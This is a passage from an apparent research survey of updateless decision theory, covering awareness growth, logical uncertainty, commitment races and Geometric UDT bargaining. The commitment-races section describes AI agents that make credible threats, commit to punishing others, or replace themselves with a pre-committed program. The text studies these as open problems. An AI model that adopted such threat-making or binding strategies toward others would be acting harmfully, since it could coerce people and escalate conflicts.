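Mahtani tests a restriction that Steele and Stefánsson had suggested for other cases, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has to stay the same only if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to it. The new possibility meets this condition if it is incompatible with both old ones. The restricted rule gives a good result in the flat example. But heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule requires their probabilities to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, the probability of heads falls to 0.4, although the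 coin is fair.

Mahtani's explanation is that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you are visiting Bob for the first time and the building looks like shared accommodation, you will be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant. If you have stayed there many times and Bob and his landlord tell you everything, you will be astonished. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference in surprise must come from something already in your mind. On this view, Alice could set c by asking how surprised she would have been to hear of a crazy predictor. But this would give her the prior she tacitly had, and an open-minded agent wants the prior it should have had.

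In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to these cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can say what a rule such as reverse Bayesianism requires at the second.

### How much do the usual arguments settle?

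Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditioning on new evidence and applies them to new possibilities. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but for new possibilities they support three different rules, none of which determines Alice's c.

Two of the arguments use expected value to compare plans for changing one's beliefs. They don't constrain the agent here, because its prior assigns no probabilities to the ways its awareness might grow and so can't be used to calculate these values.

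Another two show that an agent's plans will lose it money or accuracy, however the world turns out, unless its present probabilities are a weighted average of those it might later adopt. Unreasonable plans can easily meet this requirement. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You could plan to lower the probability of "left" to 5/12 if you learn to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. You have no reason for either change, but they average out to one half. Since an agent can balance any change with an opposite one planned for a case that never arises, the requirement doesn't constrain what the agent actually does.

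In the last two arguments, the agent uses its old probabilities to judge which new ones are best. If it has only subdivided a possibility it already had, it will judge the old probabilities best, so each old possibility should keep the same total probability. If the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as the crazy predictor does for Alice, the old probabilities don't cover everything that might happen, so these arguments don't constrain the new probabilities either.

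Even when a new possibility only subdivides an old one, Pettigrew thinks it is too strict to require the agent to keep the old total. Suppose you give Jan a one-third chance each of being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, only because you have no information favoring any of them. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, as you would have done if you had known about all four from the start. The probability that Jan is a liberal then rises to one half, which also violates reverse Bayesianism.

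He explains that the last two arguments work only while you still treat your prior as authoritative, and a new possibility can lead you to stop. This typically happens when you realize that you would have started with different probabilities had you been aware of the possibility. You are then free to choose new starting probabilities over the larger set of possibilities and update them on all your evidence. Usually this changes only a few of your opinions. For example, learning of a new political position may change your opinion of Jan but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

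An open-minded agent also goes back to the beginning and resets its prior over everything it can now conceive of. Pettigrew's agent then updates on its evidence to decide what to believe, while the open-minded agent chooses a policy using the new prior without updating it. If Pettigrew is right, however, there may be no single prior that Alice should have had. He argues that rationality doesn't settle when an agent is no longer bound by its old probabilities, and he assumes that the same evidence can allow more than one rational set of probabilities. Alice might then reasonably choose 0.05 and dare, or choose 0.3 and swerve.

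### Leaving room for "something else"

This assumes that Alice began by giving all her probability to normal predictors. She could have reserved some for "something else". Many philosophers reject such catch-all possibilities because they see no principled way to assign a probability to something whose content nobody can specify. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory requires them anyway. Under this theory, an agent with an opinion about a claim must also have one about its negation. So someone given a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems must also assign some probability to its being neither.

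On de Canson's view, awareness growth always splits an old possibility into finer ones. If this person first hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again". The prior already covered short stories under "something else", so describing the change requires no revision to the standard theory.

De Canson also disputes that catch-all possibilities are especially hard to assess. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, it probably isn't an ordinary novel or a book of poems, even if the recipient can't say what else it might be. Physicists who know how many past theories failed can be confident that the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet. Ordinary possibilities can be harder to assess. If the friend has never mentioned novels or poetry, the recipient may have little basis for judging which of the two the book is.

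If Alice had a catch-all, it could limit an opponent's influence over her. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of 5 percent at the start and keeps that total when she later divides it. Crazy predictors can then get at most 5 percent, so she keeps daring, and a normal predictor gains nothing by making her think of crazy ones. But de Canson's account of how possibilities divide doesn't by itself require her to keep the total, and Pettigrew's example of the two kinds of liberal is a reason to think she needn't.

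A catch-all also brings the unknown cases into the optimality proof, but Alice then has to guess how well each policy would do against opponents she can't describe. Suppose she gives "something else" 25 percent, and guesses that in those cases she would lose 5 on average by always daring and still lose 1 by swerving when dared. Daring is then worth −1.25, so her best policy is to swerve when dared, even before she has thought of crazy predictors. Once she can describe them, she may find that her guess of 5 was far too low or far too high, and she will again have to decide whether to keep the policy she based on it.

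## What if the agent has not yet worked out which policy is best?

An agent may have thought of every possibility that matters and still not know which policy is best, because it hasn't finished the calculation. The optimality proof assumes that the calculation is finished. An agent that is still working out the best policy will discover new facts, and some of them, such as what an opponent is bound to do, can change which policy looks best. If the agent wants to choose by its prior, it must decide whether that means its beliefs before it observed anything or before it thought about anything.

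### A digit of π instead of a coin

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle. For example, Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of π. The definition of π fixes the answer, so anyone with enough computing power could find it without observing the world.

Most people would give a 50% chance that the digit is even. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because anything that follows from axioms an agent is certain of must also be certain. To obey that rule, an agent would need to know every consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction, which Yuan also introduces, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and revising them as more proofs come in. It ensures that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against these probabilities while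 risking only a limited amount.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega reports that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. An odd digit takes the place of heads, and the stakes are unchanged. If an agent considered odd and even equally likely before calculating the digit, it will value a policy of paying at the same $4,950 as in the original problem. An agent is updateless about the digit if it keeps using those probabilities to choose a policy, even after working out the digit.

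*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) remarks that this can look like paying because 2 + 2 = 4 to an agent that has done the calculation, but it also gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit but has to write a program that can, and that program will face Omega. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. The post points out that writing a program that pays is equivalent to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would take the bet will write a program that pays. If the AI itself would refuse to pay after doing the calculation, it has a reason to replace itself with that program.

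UDT then seems to need a *logical prior*, a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical claims. Someone has to choose how much mathematics this prior contains, and the choice can change what UDT recommends. If the prior includes the digit, UDT recommends refusing, but it recommends paying if the prior leaves the digit uncertain. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls having to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT" and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include.

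### What would the agent have done if the digit were different?

Unlike a coin, which could have landed on its other side, a digit of π could not have been different. If the digit is odd, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done in the impossible situation where it is even. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossibles*. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs them. If an agent is a deterministic program, for instance, even supposing that it returns a different output means supposing something impossible.

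Nesov suggested that Omega could edit the agent's program. Omega would find the part that calculates whether the digit is odd, replace its result with the opposite answer, and see whether the edited program pays. A reader asked how this would work for the fact that 1 is odd, and concluded that nothing objective determines what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the answer depends on how Omega makes the edit. Nesov replied that such an edit is harder because more of the agent's knowledge depends on the fact, but that the idea still applies.

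There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if Omega *told* it that the digit was even, because Omega can run the agent's program on that message. This method doesn't work for an agent that checks the digit itself because, as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out, a correct check of an odd digit will find that it is odd.

Other commenters considered comparing proofs. The false premise that the digit is even implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses, so Omega could go by whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. But if the digit's true value has a very short proof, the shortest proof of either conclusion may use the contradiction and have nothing to do with the agent. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes another attempt, which scores each complete mathematical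 theory by the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check and gives a statement the score of the best theory that contains it. This allows degrees between true and false, but it ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different.

A later forum discussion produced a version that avoids impossible suppositions. At the start, nobody can calculate the digit. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can calculate it. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p, and if it is odd, Omega asks for the dollar. If Omega predicts well, a policy of paying is worth

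0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

by the early odds. Omega has only made an ordinary forecast while the digit was unknown. The agent that finds an odd digit still has to decide whether to act on the early odds, so the trouble with counterpossibles isn't enough to dismiss the problem.

### Which conclusions should the agent use?

An agent that expects Omega's offer has a reason not to let its behavior depend on the digit, but knowing mathematics is useful for many other things. Soto, who worked on this problem with Demski, observes that the two aims would not conflict if the agent knew exactly when the digit would help. If the digit were useful only for answering a question on a television quiz, the agent could commit to calculating it on the show, answering, and then forgetting it. But an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face or which conclusions will be useful in them.

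It doesn't help for the agent to learn everything first and then decide what to use, for the reason Soto gave about information in general. If the agent's rule for using its conclusions depends on those conclusions, the agent loses the benefit of commitment, and if it doesn't, the agent has committed in ignorance. A further rule for choosing between such rules has the same problem, which leads to an infinite regress.

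The agent could have a separate program screen its conclusions. Soto considers a simple program that rejects any statement containing the word "Dare", and an elaborate one that runs a copy of the agent's reasoning. The simple program will block some useful statements and miss some harmful ones. The copy has to understand a harmful conclusion before rejecting it, so an opponent may be able to influence what it lets through. The agent also learns by studying either program to see what it would reject. The framework Soto developed with Demski left what to update on as a free parameter.

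### Commitment races

The regress gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought for long. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. Whichever agent commits first therefore has an advantage, like the driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel.

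An agent loses the chance to commit first when it learns of another's commitment before making its own, regardless of which comes earlier in clock time. It can learn of a commitment just by reasoning about what the other agent will do, so thinking about an opponent is itself risky. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so agents of this kind have an incentive to do it early.

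They also have reasons to wait and learn more. Kokotajlo claims that the race makes them commit sooner than would otherwise be best, although they would all benefit if everyone waited. In his example, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose the best available deals lie on a straight line between one that gives A 0 and B 10 and one that gives A 10 and B 5, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution picks the deal with the highest product, which gives A 10 and B 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, here about 6.7 each. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, each will regard the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

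Kokotajlo adds that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai lists these races among open problems. He notes that they extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and that it isn't clear how to make updatelessness about logic work.

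### Would very capable agents coordinate?

Soto thinks that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, for two reasons. The first is *trapped priors*, where an agent never responds to some kind of evidence because of its early beliefs, so it can't use that evidence to discover that those beliefs were wrong. The second is that agents with different priors fail to coordinate because they commit to incompatible policies. This is consistent with the optimality proof, which uses each agent's own prior to evaluate it, because Soto is asking how such agents would do in the actual world.

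Soto compares agents that stake everything on their prior to gamblers who maximize expected wealth. When offered a series of even-money bets with a 60 percent chance of winning, such a gambler stakes everything each time. After ten rounds, the gambler's expected wealth is about six times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is only 0.6 percent. Someone who stakes a fifth of their money each time has lower expected wealth but can't lose everything. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may likewise do very well in a few worlds and badly in the rest. But agents that always update might lose most of their resources to exploiters, and Soto doesn't know which effect is larger.

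Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to avoid such races, which he thinks happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide. He considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player's expected gain is then just under $5, which is less than the fair split would give them, however early they committed to the demand.

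This rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the other player sincerely believes $6 is fair, the two players fail to agree about one time in six, which wastes about $1.67 on average. But the rule deters only players who take it into account. A player who committed to demanding $6 before thinking about how others would respond will keep demanding it. Dai doubted that Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game could be turned into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't know how to solve the underlying problem and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

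Greater intelligence may help less than expected. Soto points out that as a machine gets better at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also to take advantage of each other. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate without falling into commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) took the opposite view of artificial superintelligence, arguing that an agent can resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after making a commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

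### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post suggested that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but update on everything it calculates. Under this rule, the agent pays if it sees Omega's coin land tails but refuses if it calculates that the digit of π is even. The agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so the commenter expected commitment races to end reasonably. The agent can still cooperate in many problems that involve prediction.

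The commenter accepted that such an agent does badly when Omega uses π, but didn't expect this to happen often. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* discusses a less exotic case in which it would also do badly, a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing time than the agent. The agent can therefore calculate what the predictor has put in the opaque box. An agent that updates on the answer takes both boxes whatever the answer is. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty, so with the usual prizes the agent gets $1,000. An agent that chose its policy at an earlier stage of its reasoning, which the predictor can reproduce, takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

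The commenter thought an agent could recover some of these losses by committing in advance, for example by building another agent. Soto answered that the original agent would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much, so the commitment might be bad. The commenter didn't claim otherwise, but was willing to lose some value because the consequences of being updateless about logic looked much worse.

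Soto also doubted that the line between observation and computation is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument against a strict division between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter replied that one can still draw the line within a single agent. An agent with a prior over universes and a channel for observations is updateless with respect to that prior and updates on its own internal calculations. This definition is clear, but it can lead the agent to treat the same fact in two ways. The agent pays Omega if it reads on a calculator that the digit is even, because that is an observation, but refuses if it does the same calculation in its head. The comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* give another example, a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. An agent that doesn't know what is in the safe is ignorant of a physical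 fact, but only because it hasn't done the mathematics.

Soto thought some agents might gain by ignoring the line even if all agents drew it in the same place. He would respect it if he were very sure that everyone else would. In Chicken, for instance, opponents could gain by committing to insist, because the agent will work this out and yield. But yielding is much less bad for the agent than crashing, which supports the commenter's view that the loss is tolerable as long as the agent concedes little in each encounter.

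Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher who compared lasting entanglements to traps, holds a related view. Kosoy would have agents rely on their prior about physics but learn about logic. Formally, this is a *no-regret* condition, which roughly requires that an agent's losses from not knowing the answers at the start become negligible in the long run. An agent can meet such a condition without using each conclusion as soon as it reaches it, so Kosoy's position is less rigid than the commenter's rule. Kosoy believes, but has not yet proved, that the condition implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, under which an agent's old beliefs eventually stop governing its choices. A proof would also have to cover physical coins, because Eventual Learning requires an agent to stop paying for an old coin toss as well as for an old digit of π.

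## Can bargaining between hypotheses decide how far to deviate?

Under Eventual Learning, an agent stops paying for a coin toss once the toss is old enough, no matter how much Omega asks for. Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski an approach that could instead limit the size of the sacrifice. The agent divides its prior into *hypotheses*, each a group of branches with its own probabilities, and follows a policy that the hypotheses could have agreed on by bargaining. The bargaining is a metaphor. The agent calculates what a policy would gain or lose under each hypothesis and weighs the results using a rule from bargaining theory.

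An agent that maximizes expected utility will give up everything on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski compares worlds like theirs to utility monsters, imaginary creatures that get so much enjoyment from everything that maximizing total happiness means giving them all of it. He asks whether a fair way of weighing hypotheses would let an agent mostly ignore such worlds.

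### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree on how to do it, and get nothing otherwise. What they get without an agreement is the *fallback point*. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, considers only agreements that leave nobody below the fallback point. Among these, it picks the one with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

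where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the fallback point. If utility is proportional to money, each person gets $50. If the first person would get $20 without an agreement, the product is highest when that person gets $60.

The two utilities don't need a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

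*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this solution to someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of the two people, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of that theory's probability. Maximizing the product of these terms is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of the gain. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever the gain doubles, so going from $1 million to $2 million counts the same as going from $1 to $2. Very large prizes therefore have much less influence than they do on expected utility.

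### Five requests on one toss

Demski's toy example is a short version of the repeated mugging. Omega makes its usual offer five times on a single coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. Heads and tails are the two bargaining parties, and each has a fallback of $0, so each party's gain is its final wealth.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Expected wealth at 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
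| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The product is highest if the agent pays twice. UDT would pay all five times, so under the 50-50 prior the bargain's expected value is $14,850 lower than UDT's.

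Omega can't get a third payment by raising the prize. If it offers R dollars for each payment, paying twice has a product of 600R + 150,000 and paying three times has a product of 600R + 100,000. If the agent could pay any amount for a proportional prize, it would never give up more than half its money on tails. If it also weighted the two sides by their probabilities, the share it gave up would never exceed the probability of heads. If that probability were 0.001, the agent would give up at most 50 cents of its $500, however large the prize.

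Demski points out that some fixed prior can justify the result of such a bargain, though that prior may not give a fair coin even odds. Here it would have to give heads a weight of 1/101, so that a payment's expected gain on heads equals its expected cost on tails. But at that weight all six rows of the table are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer paying twice to paying five times or not at all.

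The result also depends heavily on the $0 fallback, which assumes that the agent loses its $500 in both branches if there is no agreement. But an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $500. If we use that as the fallback, any payment leaves the tails branch worse off than no agreement would, so the agent never pays. Demski recognizes that the heads branch has nothing to give the tails branch in return, so he asks readers to imagine the payments as part of some larger bargain.

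### Geometric UDT

Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* in 2025. The fallback is now the policy b that an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis H, the gain from a policy f is

E(u | H, f) − E(u | H, b),

where E(u | H, f) is the expected utility of f if H is true. The agent chooses the policy with the highest product of these gains over all hypotheses. In a second version, it first raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. Demski says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that others might also work.

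The agent must still exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below the fallback, because two losses multiply to a positive number, as a commenter on *Geometric UDT* noted. Suppose the AI will find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, and people care only about their own world. The updateful policy is to make what they value, which is worth 90 in one world and 100 in the other. Making the opposite in each world is worth nothing, so the gains relative to the fallback are −90 and −100, and their product is 9,000. Without the restriction, the AI would therefore make the wrong thing in both worlds.

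The same commenter worried that the second version favors improbable hypotheses when the values are below 1. This is not a real problem, because changing the units of utility can make the values larger without affecting which policy is chosen.

### Which branches belong together?

With the updateful fallback, whether the agent pays Omega depends on how it groups the branches into hypotheses. If one hypothesis contains both sides of the coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so there is no agreement and the agent refuses.

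The grouping therefore determines what the agent is updateless about. If its whole prior is a single hypothesis, it follows ordinary UDT. If every branch is a separate hypothesis, it departs from updateful choice only when doing so makes no branch worse off.

Such departures are possible. A second predictor might use the same toss but reverse the sides, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails to an agent that would have paid. An updateful agent refuses to pay either predictor and gets nothing. Agreeing to pay both is worth $9,900 whichever side comes up, so a bargaining agent agrees even if it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. This is a simple case of the larger bargain Demski had in mind.

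The agent reaches this bargain only if it considers the two offers together. Each offer alone makes one side worse off, so an agent that considers them separately refuses both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar problem in bargaining between moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal probability to two theories, one that gives most weight to extinction and one that gives most weight to not killing. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the result has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both.

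They regard this as a defect because nobody can consider every decision at once, and a usable theory should give roughly the same answer for smaller descriptions of a problem. An updateless agent is meant to choose a complete policy, so in principle it bargains only once. But an agent with limited computing power would also have to divide up its decisions, and might miss some agreements.

The timing of the bargaining also matters. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider experts with different priors who update on new data and then use the Nash solution to choose a treatment. In Geometric UDT, the bargain covers what to do after every possible observation, so a hypothesis can do worse after some observations and make up for it after others.

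Grouping branches into hypotheses gives Demski's distinction between prior reasons and good reasons a formal counterpart. The agent weighs branches within a hypothesis by their prior probabilities, as if it fully trusted those probabilities, but it doesn't let a gain under one hypothesis make up for a loss under another. An agent that endorses even odds for a fair coin, but not its odds for Earth against Lizard World, could put both sides of the coin in one hypothesis and the two worlds in separate ones. However, the formula doesn't determine how to group the branches, so the agent must already know which weights it endorses.

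Using probabilities as exponents helps with a smaller problem, which is that splitting a hypothesis into two identical copies would count its gain twice in the unweighted version. With the weights, the copies' exponents add up to the original one, so the split makes no difference, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note for moral theories. But heads and tails are not copies of each other, and separating them still changes the agent's answer from paying to refusing.

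### Which updateful policy is the fallback?

Suppose the agent treats Earth and Lizard World as separate hypotheses and has a month of evidence that it is on Earth. Demski suggests two fallbacks, which lead to opposite answers.

One option is to follow ordinary updateful evidential decision theory. An agent that does this refuses to pay Omega after tails, which is what the lizards reward. Changing to a policy of paying would gain $4,950 on Earth but lose the reward in Lizard World, so there is no agreement to change and the agent still refuses. This holds however small the reward is and however improbable the lizards are, whereas ordinary UDT would pay if the reward were small enough.

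The other fallback is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities and does what is best under that hypothesis. After a month, the agent would almost always draw Earth. If it then follows the policy that was best for Earth before the toss, it pays Omega. Switching to refusal would now make Earth worse off, so the agent pays Omega no matter how large the lizards' reward is.

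The second fallback protects Earth from the lizards, but the agent needs a reason to prefer it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty, because there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each theory and a random draw among the theories' favorite options. They say the fallback only has to make the whole approach give satisfactory answers. An agent that chose its fallback this way would need an independent idea of how much to sacrifice for the lizards, which the bargain was supposed to determine.

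### Puppies and rainbows again

Geometric UDT does better in the case Demski designed it for, where both hypotheses about people's values are nosy neighbors, meaning that each gives the other world as much weight as its own. Let s be the fraction of each world that the AI fills with rainbows, added across the two worlds, so that s ranges from 0 (both full of puppies) to 2 (both full of rainbows). A policy is worth 100s if people value rainbows and 90(2 − s) if they value puppies. If the AI makes what people value in each world, s is 1, and the policy is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis.

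With this as the fallback, the gains are 100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s). One is negative whenever the other is positive, so no policy, pure or mixed, is better for both hypotheses. The AI has no reason to leave the fallback, so it makes whatever it learns people value. This also holds if people care less about the other world than about their own. Unlike UDT's choice, the result doesn't depend on how hard puppies are to make.

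Demski's main argument for the proposal is that it gives each hypothesis a guarantee that UDT does not. Whatever people turn out to value, they can expect at least as much as they would have received from an updateful AI.

The guarantee lowers the AI's expected utility under its own prior, from 100 for always making rainbows to 95 for making what people value. Demski calls the original 50-50 odds the *honest prior* and says that Geometric UDT follows a *fair prior*, which in this example gives rainbows a weight of 9/19 and puppies 10/19. These weights make the policies tie, as in the five muggings, so an AI that simply followed UDT with the fair prior might still make only rainbows.

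Demski has already granted that an agent shouldn't accept the loss if the honest prior fully captures what people care about. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, he mentions *Knightian uncertainty* as another possible justification for accepting it, though he hasn't worked it out. Under Knightian uncertainty, an agent lacks the definite probabilities it would need to maximize expected utility. Another commenter suggested that people want an AI to follow a good process for finding out what they value, not to average over possible values, and that a properly built AI would just follow that process. The commenter thought updateless reasoning would be fine for people without this preference.

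### Hypotheses with opposite values

Demski acknowledges that Geometric UDT works badly when some hypotheses about values are opposites. Suppose the AI also considers one hypothesis on which paperclips are good and another on which they are equally bad, and both apply to paperclips in every world. It finds a policy that gains 10 under the puppy hypothesis and 10 under the rainbow hypothesis without changing the number of paperclips. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the AI is indifferent between the two, even though the new policy is better under two hypotheses and worse under none. Changing the number of paperclips wouldn't help, because the outcome would then be worse under one of the paperclip hypotheses.

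When a commenter asked whether one such pair spoils the whole bargain, Demski agreed that it does. A single hypothesis would also spoil it if the fallback already gave that hypothesis the best possible outcome, because its gain would always be zero. The agent could leave out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain from any permitted policy. It could then make the improvement for puppies and rainbows.

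But the repair fails if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because any gain under one hypothesis is then a loss under its opposite, and the agent can never improve on the fallback. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning produces the hypotheses. He suggests the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values. To choose the coalition, the agent would have to decide which hypotheses it can safely ignore.

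### Can an agent divide a single decision?

Soto objected in a comment that paying Omega only a limited number of times still leaves a choice between learning and commitment in each decision. He compared this to having five cakes. You can eat some and keep the others, but you can't eat a cake and still have it.

Demski replied that this was compatible with his own view, which was mainly about series of decisions. The table of five muggings fits both descriptions. An agent that pays twice gets $20,000 of the possible $50,000 on heads and keeps $300 of its $500 on tails, but it still either pays or refuses each time. The bargaining formula gives the number of requests to accept only after someone has chosen the fallback and the grouping.

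Demski added that one can also slice a single cake, which corresponds to choosing at random, though he thought this was splitting hairs. Suppose an agent has only $100 and gets a single request, and Omega pays on heads in proportion to the probability that the agent would pay on tails. If the agent pays with probability q and the fallback is $0, the product is

(100 + 10,000q) × (100 − 100q),

which is highest when q is 0.495. Randomizing could also help with an offer that an agent can't divide over time, such as a reward for refusing every counterfactual mugging. The agent could toss a coin at the start and then either always refuse or always pay.

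Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to be wary of this. In one of their examples, James is unsure whether to spend a charitable budget on poverty or on animal welfare. The Nash solution can recommend dividing the money, but using a suitably weighted coin to decide where the whole budget goes would satisfy it equally well. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

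The same problem affects the AI with fully nosy hypotheses. It could toss a fair coin to decide whether to fill both worlds with rainbows or puppies. The expected value would be 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, the same as if the AI had made what they value. Geometric UDT therefore ranks the two policies equally, although the coin toss has a one-half chance of leaving people with nothing they value. The AI would need a further rule to exclude the coin toss, such as keeping to the fallback whenever no policy improves on it.
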